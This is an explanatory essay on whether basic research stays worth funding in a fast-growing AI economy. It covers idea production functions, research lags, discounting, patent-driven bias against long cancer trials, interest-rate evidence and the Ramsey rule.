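# Basic research investment in AI-driven economies and whether automated research can sustain growth

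## What basic research is and how growth depends on it

Basic research, or foundational science, is the attempt to understand how something works without a particular application in mind. Its benefits usually come late and may take decades, and most go to people who did not help fund it. Funders also give up the chance to put the same money into something with quicker returns.

Artificial intelligence may affect that choice in two ways. A fast-growing AI economy could make slow science look like a poor investment just when the economy needs more science to keep growing. AI could also make science cheaper and faster through automated research, in which AI systems, with or without robots, do tasks that human researchers used to do. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) describes wide optimism that AI will speed up discovery, after years in which economists worried that research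 was yielding less and less. Whether basic research would still be worth its cost in such an economy, and whether automated research could keep technology advancing, depends on how research leads to growth and how much distant benefits are worth.

### From discovery to product

Countries that collect statistics on research and development (R&D) share definitions from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) divides R&D into three types. Basic research seeks new knowledge without a specific practical goal, applied research seeks new knowledge with such a goal, and experimental development draws on research to make new or better products and processes.

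One of the manual's examples follows a line of work from basic research to development. A biologist who develops a new method for classifying the sequences of immunoglobulins, the antibody proteins with which the body recognises infections, is doing basic research, and need not have any disease in mind. Investigators who try to distinguish the antibodies for different diseases are doing applied research. Development begins when a team uses knowledge of the structure of the antibody for one disease to work out how to synthesise it, and tests it on patients who have agreed to an experimental treatment. If the treatment works, a company can manufacture and sell it.

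Real projects are often less orderly. The OECD warns that development can feed back into basic research, and that basic research sometimes leads straight to a product. Research with "no application in view" can still have a broad aim. A company may study energy saving without a particular device in mind because it expects to need the answers. The OECD counts this as "oriented" basic research.

To classify a project, the manual's users ask how long it will probably take to produce usable results and how broad its possible uses are. More fundamental work has a broader range of uses. They can also look at what happens to the results, since researchers usually publish basic findings and seldom sell them, while the owner of an applied result can patent it or keep it secret. Basic research is hard to fund largely because its results take a long time to become useful and are hard to charge for.

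### Why ideas drive long-run growth

The economist Benjamin Jones (2026) points out in *AI in Research & Development* that income per person in the United States, after inflation, is now 18 to 20 times what it was in 1870. He attributes this rise of about 2% a year mainly to new ways of doing things. For example, traveling from Illinois to California took five or six months by covered wagon in the mid-nineteenth century and now takes under five hours by jet, an improvement that adding more wagons could not have achieved.

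Ideas have this power because they are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at the same time. The economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this property in 1990 and later won a Nobel Prize for it. Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, compares a computer with a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use a program that somebody wrote once.

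The 2025 Asterisk essay *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* illustrates Romer's argument with a factory that makes 100 cars a day. An owner who wants to make 200 must build a second factory and hire a second workforce, but does not have to reinvent the car or the assembly line. Doubling the workers and machines doubles the number of cars, and improving the design at the same time more than doubles it. Without better designs, growth would dwindle, because each additional machine adds less than the one before. A country that relied on machines alone would have to reinvest a growing share of its output to maintain the same growth rate, until the required share passed 100%.

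In Charles Jones's simplest model, total output equals A^σ × L, where L is the number of workers who make goods, A is the stock of ideas, and σ (sigma) is a positive number for how much ideas matter in production. Output per worker is therefore A^σ, because each worker can use the whole stock of ideas, however many others share it. A worker's output from machines, by contrast, depends on the number of machines per person.

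Research is what makes A grow. Economists describe the link with an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of technological progress from research effort and the existing level of technology:

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^−β

R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and includes both basic and applied work. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplication. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles technology's growth rate. If λ is ½, because many researchers are chasing the same discoveries, doubling their number raises the growth rate by only about 40%. The exponent β (beta) measures diminishing returns, or how quickly further progress gets harder as technology advances. If β is 0, progress does not get harder. If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate that a given research effort can produce, and if β is 3, each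 doubling cuts it to an eighth.

### The evidence that ideas are getting harder to find

Many growth models assume that β is zero. In these models, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a steady percentage forever, and a permanent research subsidy permanently raises the growth rate. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption against historical data and found that it failed in every case it examined.

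Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That is growth of around 35% a year, which the industry sustained for nearly half a century. By the end of that period, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the working paper of the same title, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) put the fall in research productivity, or progress per researcher, at 6.8% a year. They calculated the number of researchers by dividing research budgets by the pay of skilled workers, so money spent on equipment counts too.

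They made the same calculation for the whole US economy. Between the 1930s and the early 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold, while the growth of productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital) fell somewhat, so progress per researcher fell by a factor of 41.

Assuming λ is 1, Charles Jones estimates from these histories that β is about 0.2 for chips and about 3 for the US economy. β measures how much harder research gets for each unit of progress, so it is low for chips because they improved enormously while research productivity fell steeply. Multiplying 0.2 by 35% a year gives 7% a year, close to the measured fall. β is higher for the economy as a whole because technology advanced far more slowly there, and research productivity still fell by about 5% a year.

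Some critics object to measuring research productivity by percentage growth. Matt Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, which shares its title with the original paper, illustrates the disagreement with corn. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from around 100 bushels to around 150. A critic can say that the same effort produced the same gain every year, so ideas became no harder to find. Bloom and colleagues would reply that the growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1%. Both describe the same case, β = 1 in the equation. The percentage matters more for long-run growth, because the 2% rise in living standards that economists want to explain is itself a percentage.

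Figures for the whole economy include every new industry, which largely addresses the objection that progress comes mostly from new kinds of technology, such as the car, and is missed by counting improvements within one technology. Health figures also include new kinds of technology, since antibiotics and gene therapy both count towards the years of life that medicine saves, and each further year has still taken more research.

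A harder challenge is that ideas may not be getting harder to find. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of R&D had risen. Growth in a firm's patents also tracked growth in its productivity about as closely as before, but firms' average growth after accounting for patents declined. The extra patents don't seem trivial. According to an Asterisk essay on a 2025 version of the study, firms now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per R&D dollar as in 1977, where a breakthrough is a patent whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The essay attributes the slower growth to markets becoming worse at shifting business from less productive firms to more productive ones.

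This is good evidence about companies but weaker evidence about basic research, most of which takes place in universities and leads to journal articles. Clancy has only rough indicators for science itself. Before the 1970s, nearly 90% of science Nobels went to discoveries from the preceding 20 years, and the share is now closer to 50%. When two researchers asked scientists to compare pairs of prizewinning discoveries, the scientists showed no clear preference for those made since the 1940s over older ones, although far more people now do science. Prizes are a crude measure, but these results suggest diminishing returns.

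The debate is unresolved, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) notes that the rival explanations have also drawn criticism. Both camps accept that the United States does far more research than it used to but does not grow faster for it. A β well above zero fits that history as a summary of everything between research spending and growth. If Fort and colleagues are right, β partly reflects a drag from the wider economy that better science would not remove. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US policy organisation, concludes that millions of artificial researchers might therefore not bring a productivity boom by themselves.

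### Why growth fades when research effort stands still

With β above zero, research has to keep expanding to hold growth steady. In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy pictures a staircase on which each step takes twice as many inventor-years as the last. If the number of inventors also doubles with each step, every step takes the same amount of time. If the number stays constant, each step takes twice as long as the last, and the growth rate halves with each step.

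The idea production function gives the speed of the fade. Hold R constant and let g₀ be the growth rate at the start. After t years the growth rate is

g₀ ÷ (1 + β × g₀ × t)

If growth starts at 2% and β = 3, it falls to 1% after about 17 years, 0.5% after 50 and 0.3% after a century. Technology keeps improving, but it does not quite double over the century, whereas steady 2% growth would have multiplied it by seven.

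For growth to settle at a constant rate, research effort must keep growing. The long-run growth rate of technology is then λ times the growth rate of effort, divided by β. Rich countries have increased research effort partly by moving a rising share of their workers into research, which cannot continue indefinitely. Charles Jones already finds signs of a slowdown. US research employment grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1% a year from 2003 to 2018. Once the share levels off, only population growth can enlarge the research workforce. Jones estimates that population growth of 1% a year would raise living standards by about 0.3% a year, far below the historical 2%. In much of the world, birth rates now point to shrinking populations.

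Automated research could end this dependence on the number of people. As a country gets richer, it can build more computers even if it doesn't have more scientists, so research effort could grow along with the economy. That might be enough to sustain growth, and in some models it makes growth explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising.

### What a distant benefit is worth today

Whether a particular piece of research is worth buying also depends on timing, because the cost comes now, the benefit comes later, and the money could earn interest in the meantime. The real interest rate, r, is the yearly return on lending after inflation. At a real rate of 2%, $100 lent today becomes $102 of purchasing power next year, so a promise of that amount next year is worth $100 today. Economists call the $100 the present value of the promise, and they call converting future sums into present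 ones discounting.

Suppose that a discovery will bring benefits of $1 million in 30 years. At an interest rate of 2%, a lender would need to put aside about $552,000 today to have $1 million by then, so the discovery's present value is $552,000. At 5%, its present value is only about $231,000. If the research costs $400,000, it is worth funding at 2% but not at 5%.

The return on research also depends on whose benefits are counted. If a company could spend $10 million on research worth $50 million in present value to the world, but expected to collect only a tenth of that value through sales and licences, it would lose $5 million and so would turn the project down. The private return, which counts only what comes back to the funder, is negative, but the social return, which counts the benefits to everyone, is five dollars for each dollar spent. Economists call the other $45 million a spillover,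 a benefit from research that goes to people who did not pay for it. A government that valued the benefits to everyone would fund the project.

The value of a basic research project in an AI economy therefore depends on a few quantities, which can be combined in a single formula. The discount rate was 2% or 5% in the first sum. The research lag, L, is the number of years between paying for research and its first economic benefit, 30 in that example. The captured share, s, is the fraction of the total benefit that goes to whoever paid, a tenth in the company's case. The sums left out the displacement rate, d, which is the yearly chance that a newer innovation ends the payoff from an older one. This rate may be rising. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) found in *The Rising Returns to R&D* that firms' returns to R&D had gone up sharply, but that their rivals' R&D had also become more effective, which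 shortened the life of each innovation. The paper's data cover US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, before the present wave of AI. The remaining quantity is the cost of the research, which automation could lower.

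## How delay and interest rates set the value of a research project

Once people can use a discovery, it usually brings some benefit every year rather than a single lump sum, and the benefit tends to grow with the economy. A better way to make steel, for example, is worth about twice as much to a country that makes twice as much steel. To value a research project, a funder therefore has to discount each future year's benefit and add up the results.

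### A formula for the value of a project

Let B be the yearly benefit the discovery would bring if people could use it now, at today's scale of output. If the research might fail, B is an average over possible outcomes, so a one-in-ten chance of $100 billion a year counts as $10 billion a year.

Assume that the benefit stays a fixed share of output, which grows at a rate g. After t years the benefit has grown to B × e^(gt), where e is about 2.718, the number that mathematicians use to describe continuous growth. Discounting at the real interest rate, r, multiplies that by e^(−rt). The present value of the benefit in year t is therefore

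B × e^(−(r−g)t)

Interest (r) shrinks the present value of a later benefit and growth (g) enlarges it, so only the gap between the two rates matters. Economists call this gap, r − g, the growth-adjusted discount rate. If r is 5% and g is 3%, a benefit loses about 2% of its present value for each year of delay. Continuous and yearly discounting give almost the same answers. At 2%, $1 million in 30 years is worth $549,000 today with continuous discounting and $552,000 with yearly discounting.

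No benefit arrives until the research lag, L, is over. From then on there is a yearly chance, d, that a newer innovation ends the benefit, so the chance that it is still flowing in year t is e^(−d(t−L)). Adding up the benefits of every year from L onwards, which takes a little calculus, gives B × e^(−(r−g)L) ÷ (r − g + d). A funder who captures a share s of the total gets

V = s × B × e^(−(r−g)L) / (r − g + d)

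The project is worth funding when its value, V, exceeds its cost, C. A company would set s to the share of the benefits it captures, while a government that counted the benefits to everyone would set s to 1.

Dividing a yearly benefit by r − g + d gives its total value on the day the benefit begins. With no growth or displacement, $1 a year forever is worth $20 at 5% interest, because $20 in the bank would earn $1 a year. Multiplying by e^(−(r−g)L) then discounts that total for the delay.

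The sum is finite only if r − g + d is above zero. If r is 2%, g is 3% and nothing ever displaces the discovery, each year's benefit is worth 1% more today than the previous year's, and the total is infinite. No real project has infinite value, so at least one of those assumptions must eventually fail. A displacement rate of 5% would make the total finite, but a 20-year delay would then raise the project's value by 22%, because the discovery would arrive in a much larger economy.

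### What a higher rate does to slow research

Suppose a discovery is worth $10 billion a year at today's scale, with a lag of 20 years. Suppose also that the funder counts everyone's benefits (s = 1) and no later innovation ends them (d = 0). If r − g is 2%, the lag reduces each dollar of benefit to 67 cents, and dividing by 0.02 multiplies the yearly benefit by 50, so the project is worth about $335 billion. If r − g is 12%, the lag reduces each dollar to 9 cents, and dividing by 0.12 multiplies the yearly benefit by about 8, so the project is worth about $7.6 billion.

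The higher interest rate cuts the project's value by a factor of 44. If the benefits began immediately, the value would still fall sixfold, from $500 billion to $83 billion, because the higher rate discounts later benefits more heavily. The remaining factor of 7.4 comes from applying the higher rate over the 20-year wait.

Projects with shorter lags lose much less. The table gives the value of the same discovery for different lags and rates.

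| Research lag | r − g = 2% | r − g = 5% | r − g = 12% | Fall from 2% to 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $471 billion | $172 billion | $58 billion | 8-fold |
| 6 years | $443 billion | $148 billion | $41 billion | 11-fold |
| 20 years | $335 billion | $74 billion | $7.6 billion | 44-fold |
| 30 years | $274 billion | $45 billion | $2.3 billion | 120-fold |

At a 2% interest rate, the discovery is worth 1.4 times as much with a 3-year lag as with a 20-year lag, and at 12% it is worth nearly eight times as much. At the higher rate, a funder with a limited budget would need a very good reason to choose the slower project.

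Displacement only partly reduces the effect of interest rates on a project's value. If d is 5%, the 20-year project is worth $96 billion at an interest rate of 2% and $5.3 billion at 12%, an 18-fold fall. Discounting later years more heavily lowers the value less when a rival discovery will probably have ended the benefit by then. The 20-year wait still accounts for a 7.4-fold fall, as before.

Funders can also disagree about which discount rate to use. In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers (2020) report that the rates governments used for public projects ranged from 3.5% in the United Kingdom to 7% in the United States. With growth of 1.8% a year, the 20-year project is worth about $419 billion at the British rate and $68 billion at the American one. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, used a rate of 0.2% in an estimate of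 the returns to R&D and left delay out of its model. At that rate, a 50-year lag would have reduced the returns by only about 10%.

### How long research takes to pay off

Companies can measure the development lag fairly directly because they know when they started work on a product and when they began selling it. Jones and Summers collected several estimates of this lag. In one, the median was three years, and in a survey of firms, 85% reported a lag of between one and five years. Sales may take longer to peak.

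The effects of basic research are harder to trace, since a finding may lead to other findings before anyone makes a product. A 1990 study by Adams, which Jones and Summers cite, compared academic research with later productivity growth in the industries that drew on it, and put the lag at about 20 years. Patents offer another way to measure the lag, because they cite scientific papers. On average, an inventor applies for a patent about six years after the papers it cites were published. Some research is connected to patents only through a chain of other papers, but even this work seems to start paying off within 20 years.

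From this evidence, Jones and Summers adopted lags of 3 years for development, 6 years for applied research and 20 years for basic research. Their more cautious figures are 5, 10 and 30 years. Because development takes up more than 60% of US R&D spending, the average lag for all R&D is only 6.5 years using the main figures and 10 years using the cautious ones.

In a 2026 lecture, summarised by Gerard (2026) in *Matt Clancy on Science and the Returns to R&D*, Clancy gave a similar picture, in which development pays off almost at once while basic research takes 20 years to have its greatest impact. L measures the time to the first benefit, which is shorter than the time to the greatest impact, so a lag of 20 years is best understood as a rough average for benefits that build up gradually. Records of public spending also suggest a gradual build-up. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2026), in *The Returns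 to Government R&D*, examined significant postwar changes in the research budgets of five US agencies and found that more nondefence R&D, basic and applied together, raised business productivity in the long run.

Valuing a project by its average lag causes little error when rates are low, but it can mislead when they are high. Suppose half of a discovery's benefits begin after 10 years and the other half after 30, so the average lag is 20 years. At r − g = 2%, the project is worth 2% more than if all the benefits began in year 20. At 12%, it is worth 81% more, because the early half keeps much of its value and the late half would have been worth little anyway. High rates therefore reduce the value of basic research less when it has some chance of an early use.

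Jones and Summers also calculated how delay affects the return on R&D as a whole. The United States spends about 2.7% of its output on R&D, and output per person grows by about 1.8% a year. If R&D causes all of that growth, each dollar spent on it buys a lasting benefit of about 67 cents a year. At a growth-adjusted rate of 5%, that benefit is worth $13.30 with no delay, $9.60 with a delay of 6.5 years and $4.90 with a delay of 20 years.

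At 12%, a dollar of R&D with the average lag of 6.5 years would bring back about $2.50, which is still a good investment for society. Equally productive R&D with basic research's 20-year lag would lose money, bringing back only 50 cents. These figures are probably too high, because R&D doesn't cause all growth. Jones and Summers calculate that counting the cost of the new machines that put ideas to use would reduce the no-delay return from $13.30 to between $4 and $5.30. The figures also don't measure whether a dollar of basic research returns more or less than 67 cents a year. If it returns several times as much, it could still be worth funding at 12%.

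### Why patents make long projects less attractive

A long lag can also reduce the share of a project's value that a company captures. A US patent normally lasts 20 years from filing. Drug companies file before they test a compound on patients, because a competitor might otherwise patent it first. Each year of testing then uses up a year of protection. When the patent expires, other manufacturers can sell cheap copies.

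Suppose that a company collects the whole benefit of a drug while its patent lasts and nothing afterwards. If L is the number of years from filing to first sale, the company's captured share is

s = 1 − e^(−(r−g+d)(20−L))

With r − g at 2% and no displacement, the company captures 29% of the drug's total value if testing takes 3 years, about 10% if it takes 15, and nothing if it takes 20. Lengthening testing from 3 years to 15 reduces the drug's value to society by 21% and its value to the company by 74%. For some drugs, US law restores half a year of patent protection for each year of trials, up to five years, which offsets only part of the company's loss.

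Budish, Roin and Williams (2013), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research*, looked for this effect in cancer research. They also considered a second possible cause, that company managers may be more impatient than their shareholders or society would want. Either problem would push companies towards projects that finish quickly.

Nobody can observe the lag of a project that a company never started. For cancer drugs, however, patients' survival time can be used to estimate it, because regulators usually want evidence that a drug helps patients live longer. A trial can show this quickly if most patients die within a year or two, but takes much longer if most survive for many years. In the paper's two examples from prostate cancer, a company paid for a 3-year trial in patients whose cancer had spread, while the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial in patients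 with early, localised cancer.

Budish and colleagues therefore used the five-year survival rate as a stand-in for the lag. They sorted patients into 201 groups by type and stage of cancer and counted the trials open to each group between 1973 and 2011. Patients whose cancer had spread had a survival rate of about 10%, and nearly 12,000 trials were open to them. Patients with localised cancer had a survival rate of about 70%, and just over 6,000 trials were open to them. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across the groups, a 10-percentage-point higher survival rate was associated with 8.7% fewer trials, and adjusting for the number of patients made little difference.

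Early cancers might have fewer drug trials because they are harder to treat with drugs, or because patients who expect to live for years have less demand for new ones. Leukaemias and other blood cancers provide a way to check. Regulators often accept blood cell counts as evidence that a drug for these cancers works, so companies do not have to wait to see how long patients live. Among blood cancers, groups with higher survival rates did not have fewer trials. Where survival was poor, and trials would have been short anyway, blood cancers had about as many trials as other cancers. This makes it less likely that blood cancers attracted more research simply because they were easier to study.

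Another objection is that society also prefers quick results, so some tilt towards short trials is sensible. Budish and colleagues answered it by comparing private trials with publicly funded ones. A survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer private ones, so the decline was roughly 50% larger for private trials. Nearly all trials with a known sponsor that lasted more than 20 years were publicly funded. The developers of all six drugs that US regulators had approved for preventing cancer had relied either on publicly funded trials or on an outcome that could be measured sooner than survival or the appearance of cancer.

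The researchers estimated that if other cancers had lags as short as those of blood cancers, Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 would have gained about 890,000 years of life. At $100,000 a year, that is worth $89 billion, with an error range of $7 billion to $172 billion. The estimate includes the benefit of getting any treatment sooner, so it overstates the harm from companies' bias against long projects.

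The paper acknowledges weaknesses in its comparison with public trials. The sponsor was unknown for about half of the trials. Public funders may deliberately take on the long trials that companies avoid, in which case the gap between the two doesn't measure company bias alone. The results also cannot separate the effect of patents from that of impatient managers. Even so, the blood cancer data are strong evidence that long lags reduce research spending, and the public trials are reasonable evidence that companies react too strongly. All of this evidence concerns existing drugs that need testing. Companies have even less reason to pay for basic research, which starts much further from the market.

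### Whether higher interest rates reduce research spending

The formula implies that higher rates should push money away from slow research. This is hard to test because central banks tend to raise rates during booms, when companies also spend more on research. Ma and Zimmermann (2023), in *Monetary Policy and Innovation*, dealt with this by isolating changes in the US central bank's interest rate between 1969 and 2007 that economic conditions did not explain. They then tracked research spending in the years after each change.

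After interest rates rose by one percentage point, investment in intellectual property, which includes R&D, fell by about 1% in the national accounts. R&D at publicly listed companies fell by about 3%. Venture capital, which is money invested in young companies in return for a share of ownership, fell by as much as 25% over the next one to three years, though this estimate is imprecise. Companies also filed up to 9% fewer patents in important new technologies.

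Heavier discounting of distant payoffs probably explains little of this decline. Ma and Zimmermann found larger declines in industries whose sales depend more on the state of the economy. Large listed companies also filed fewer patents, even though many had plenty of cash, which suggests they expected weaker demand for new products. Young companies with nothing to sell yet also lost funding, probably because investors became less willing to take risks.

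More importantly, the rate rises were temporary. If r is one percentage point higher for a single year, every later payoff loses about 1% of its present value. If r stays one point higher forever and growth does not change, the value of the 20-year project falls from $335 billion to $183 billion, a loss of 45%. Companies' response to a temporary rise is therefore a poor guide to how they would respond to a permanent one.

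*Monetary transmission to firm-level research and development* (Datsenko and Holm, 2026), a study of Norwegian firms that the Bank of England published in July 2026, comes closer to testing the formula. In its model, a company compares the cost of research with the value of future profits, which is divided by the discount rate minus the profits' growth rate, much like r − g above. When that gap is small, a given rise in rates lowers the value of those profits more. Fast-growing companies should therefore cut research most when rates rise, since most of their expected profits are far in the future. The effect should be strongest if they raise money by selling shares, because higher rates make investors pay less for a claim on those profits.

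The researchers combined a national R&D survey with tax records and unexpected interest rate decisions by Norway's central bank between 2001 and 2018. After rates rose by one percentage point, companies cut their in-house R&D by about 0.5% of value added, which is roughly their sales minus the cost of what they buy from other firms. This was a cut of around a tenth, since in-house R&D averaged only about 4% of value added in the sample. About 8% of the companies that would have done research stopped, at least for a time. As the model implies, companies that had been growing fast and had recently sold shares made the deepest cuts. Companies' debt levels made little difference.

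This is better evidence that the timing of payoffs matters, but the Norwegian data don't show much about the effects of permanently higher rates. The model assumes a rate rise is permanent to keep the mathematics simple, while the estimates cover companies for only five years after an unexpected rate decision.

A larger and longer rise took place in Europe in 2022 and 2023, when the European Central Bank raised its rates from 0% to 4.5%. Elfsbacka-Schmöller, Goldfayn-Frank and Schmidt (2025), in *Beyond the short run*, asked German companies how this had affected them. On average, companies said they had spent about 20% less on innovation than they would have without the rise, and many expected the cuts to continue into 2024 and 2025. Of those that cut back, 45% had stopped spending on innovation altogether. These results rely on companies' own estimates of what they would have done if rates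 had not risen, and they cover two or three years rather than decades.

The evidence on interest rates is mixed. Döttling and Ratnovski (2023) found in *Monetary policy and intangible investment* that companies' spending on intangible assets, which include knowledge from R&D, reacts less to central bank decisions than their spending on buildings and equipment. Ma and Zimmermann point out that computers spread through the 1970s and 1980s despite high interest rates, although high inflation meant that real rates were low for part of that time.

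Higher rates may lead some companies to do more research. In the model in *Innovation, Industry Equilibrium, and Discount Rates*, by Bustamante, D'Acunto and Zucchi, higher rates discourage new companies from entering an industry, and the companies already there respond by investing more in R&D. Total research in the industry can rise as a result, and the researchers report that data support the model. In the formula, fewer new rivals could mean a lower d or a higher s, which would offset some of the loss from a higher r. Higher rates also encourage companies to explore new technologies instead of exploiting the ones they have, according to SUERF's summary of the same work, *Innovation industry equilibrium and discount rates*. A calculation that changes only r may therefore overstate the damage to established companies' research.

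Neither Ma and Zimmermann nor Datsenko and Holm measured basic research separately. Mezzanotti and Simcoe, in *Financial Frictions and Innovation Investment*, used US census data that distinguish research from development to study how companies responded when funding became more expensive in the 2008 financial crisis. Companies with more debt to refinance cut R&D more. Almost all of the extra cuts fell on basic and applied research, while development hardly changed.

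That fits the formula, since research has a longer lag than development. But a company short of cash may also protect products that are close to sale because it needs the income soon, whatever discount rate it uses. Universities, which do most basic research, do not usually depend on refinancing corporate debt, so they could respond quite differently.

When a central bank raises rates, it usually weakens demand, so companies face a higher r and poorer sales at the same time. If AI instead pushed up interest rates by speeding up economic growth, the payoffs from research would grow faster too, and the value of a slow project would depend on whether r rose by more than g.

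## What faster growth does to interest rates

Economists usually connect the two rates with the Ramsey rule, a formula that goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + θg

Here ρ (rho) is impatience, or how much less people value a benefit for each year they have to wait. θ (theta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if θ is 1 and a quarter as much if θ is 2.

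People who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to save, and many would rather borrow. Interest rates then have to rise until enough people are willing to lend. A dollar lent today returns e^r dollars in a year. Each of those dollars is worth only e^(−θg) as much to a lender who has become richer, and impatience reduces their value by a further factor of e^(−ρ). Lending breaks even when these effects cancel out, at r = ρ + θg.

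Subtracting growth from both sides gives the rate that matters for research:

r − g = ρ + (θ − 1)g

This assumes that consumption per person grows as fast as total output, which is roughly true if the population is steady and people consume a constant share of what they produce.

Higher growth alone need not hurt basic research. When θ is 1, the growth-adjusted rate, r − g, equals ρ however fast the economy grows. If the economy is ten times larger when a discovery arrives, the benefit is ten times larger too, but each dollar of it is worth a tenth as much to people who are ten times richer. Faster growth raises the growth-adjusted rate when θ is above 1, making slow research less attractive, and lowers it when θ is below 1, making slow research more attractive.

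The table shows the size of these effects with ρ at 2% and a research lag (L) of 20 years. The delay factor, e^(−(r−g)L), is the value of a dollar of benefit after the lag.

| θ | r − g at 2% growth | Delay factor | r − g at 30% growth | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.82 | −13% | 13.5 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.67 | 2% | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 3% | 0.55 | 17% | 0.033 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.45 | 32% | 0.0017 |

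At θ = 2, a discovery that starts paying off in 20 years, brings in $10 billion a year at today's scale, and is never displaced is worth $112 billion today if growth is 2%, but only $52 million if growth is 30%. At 30% growth, it would have to start paying off within two and a half years to lose as little value to delay as it loses over 20 years at 2% growth.

At θ = 0.5, the same discovery is worth more if it comes later, because the economy grows faster than the rate at which future dollars are discounted. Its total value is infinite unless the displacement rate is above 13%, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on the formula at low values of θ.

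### The evidence on θ

Economists have not settled whether θ is above or below 1. They usually estimate its inverse, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people shift spending between years when interest rates change. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) note in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that researchers generally set this elasticity between 0.2 and 2, which puts θ between 0.5 and 5. Macroeconomists often put θ above 1, while economists who study asset prices typically put it below 1.

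Direct estimates differ even more. Best and colleagues, whose work the paper cites, studied how borrowers respond to the loan sizes at which mortgage rates jump, and estimated an elasticity of 0.1, or a θ of 10. Under the simple Ramsey rule, that would mean a real interest rate above 20% in an economy growing at 2%, far more than safe bonds pay in any rich country.

Chow and colleagues compared real interest rates with professional forecasters' expectations of growth over the next ten years, using surveys that cover 89 countries. Their estimates of θ range from 0.2 to 1 and average 0.53, which means real rates rose by about half a point on average when expected growth rose by one percentage point. But expected growth explained at most 27% of the variation in real rates, and only about 1% in several of the comparisons. Errors in measuring people's expectations also tend to push such estimates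 towards zero, so the true θ could be higher. The researchers put little weight on the exact number.

If θ were 0.53 in an economy growing at 30%, r − g would be about −12% and slow research would look very worthwhile. But applying that estimate to 30% growth is a large extrapolation, because the data mostly record changes in expected growth of half a percentage point or less from one survey to the next. Nobody has observed how people save when they get 30% richer every year. Economists commonly assume a θ of 1, which would leave the value of slow research unchanged, or a θ of 2, which would destroy most of it.

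### An economy that doubles every month

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy that grows far faster than 30%. In his scenario, "ems", computer models of particular human brains, do most jobs. Factories could make new workers as quickly as they make other machines, and the economy might double every few weeks.

If output doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, a continuous growth rate of 832%. At θ = 2, each month of delay would halve the value of a discovery, and a five-week lag would reduce the value by as much as a 20-year lag does now. At θ = 1, r − g would still be 2%, and a year's delay would reduce the value by only 2%.

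Neither figure means much over 20 years, because 240 doublings would multiply output by a number with 73 digits. Growth would have to slow long before that. Hanson suggests, based on the lengths of earlier eras, that the age of ems might last only a year or two. A 20-year research project would then pay off in whatever kind of economy came next.

Hanson expects ems to use less durable capital, construct buildings that do not last as long as ours, and find single-use products more attractive. He also expects slow physical transport to strongly discourage space travel. Innovation matters less to ems than to us because their growth depends more on adding workers and machines, though Hanson thinks it still matters greatly.

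In such an economy, short-lived buildings would make sense even if slow research were also worthwhile. A building provides the same floor space however large the economy gets. If its rents stay flat, the owner discounts them at the full interest rate, r. At θ = 1 and monthly doubling, r is 834%, so next year's rent is worth almost nothing today. The benefit of a discovery used throughout the economy grows with the economy, so the discount rate for it is r minus the growth rate, g.

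In an earlier essay, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) doubted that impatience would control interest rates in such conditions. He distinguished a slow mode of growth, in which human discount rates limit the return on investment, from a fast mode, in which the world's wealth limits how much people can invest. If so, the Ramsey rule would apply only to the slow mode. If investors in the fast mode reinvested everything they earned, their wealth would grow at the rate of return. Then r would equal g, and delaying a research project would not reduce its present value.

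### Interest rates as a forecast of AI

Chow and colleagues used the Ramsey rule mainly to forecast AI. They argue that long-term real interest rates would already be high if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives a real rate of 31%. Real rates in rich countries were near 2% when they wrote.

Long-term interest rates would rise before the boom began. Suppose investors expected ten more years of 1% growth and then ten years of 30% growth. A ten-year loan would still pay 2% a year, but a 20-year loan would pay an average of 16.5% a year.

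The argument also covers the possibility that AI kills everyone. People who doubt they will be alive in 20 years have less reason to save, which raises ρ and therefore r. There is some evidence that people respond this way to their own risk of dying. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

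A rise in interest rates caused by fear of extinction would be much worse for basic research than a rise caused by growth. At θ = 1, a 5% yearly risk of extinction would raise r − g from 2% to 7%, and the economy would not be larger to make up for it. The 20-year delay factor would fall from 0.67 to 0.25.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and growth using inflation-linked bonds. Payouts on these bonds rise with prices, so their yields are real interest rates. Earlier researchers had mostly subtracted an estimate of expected inflation from the yields on ordinary bonds, and had found a weak or even negative link between rates and growth. Chow and colleagues plotted real yields in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada against economic growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years, and found that higher real yields tended to come before faster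 growth.

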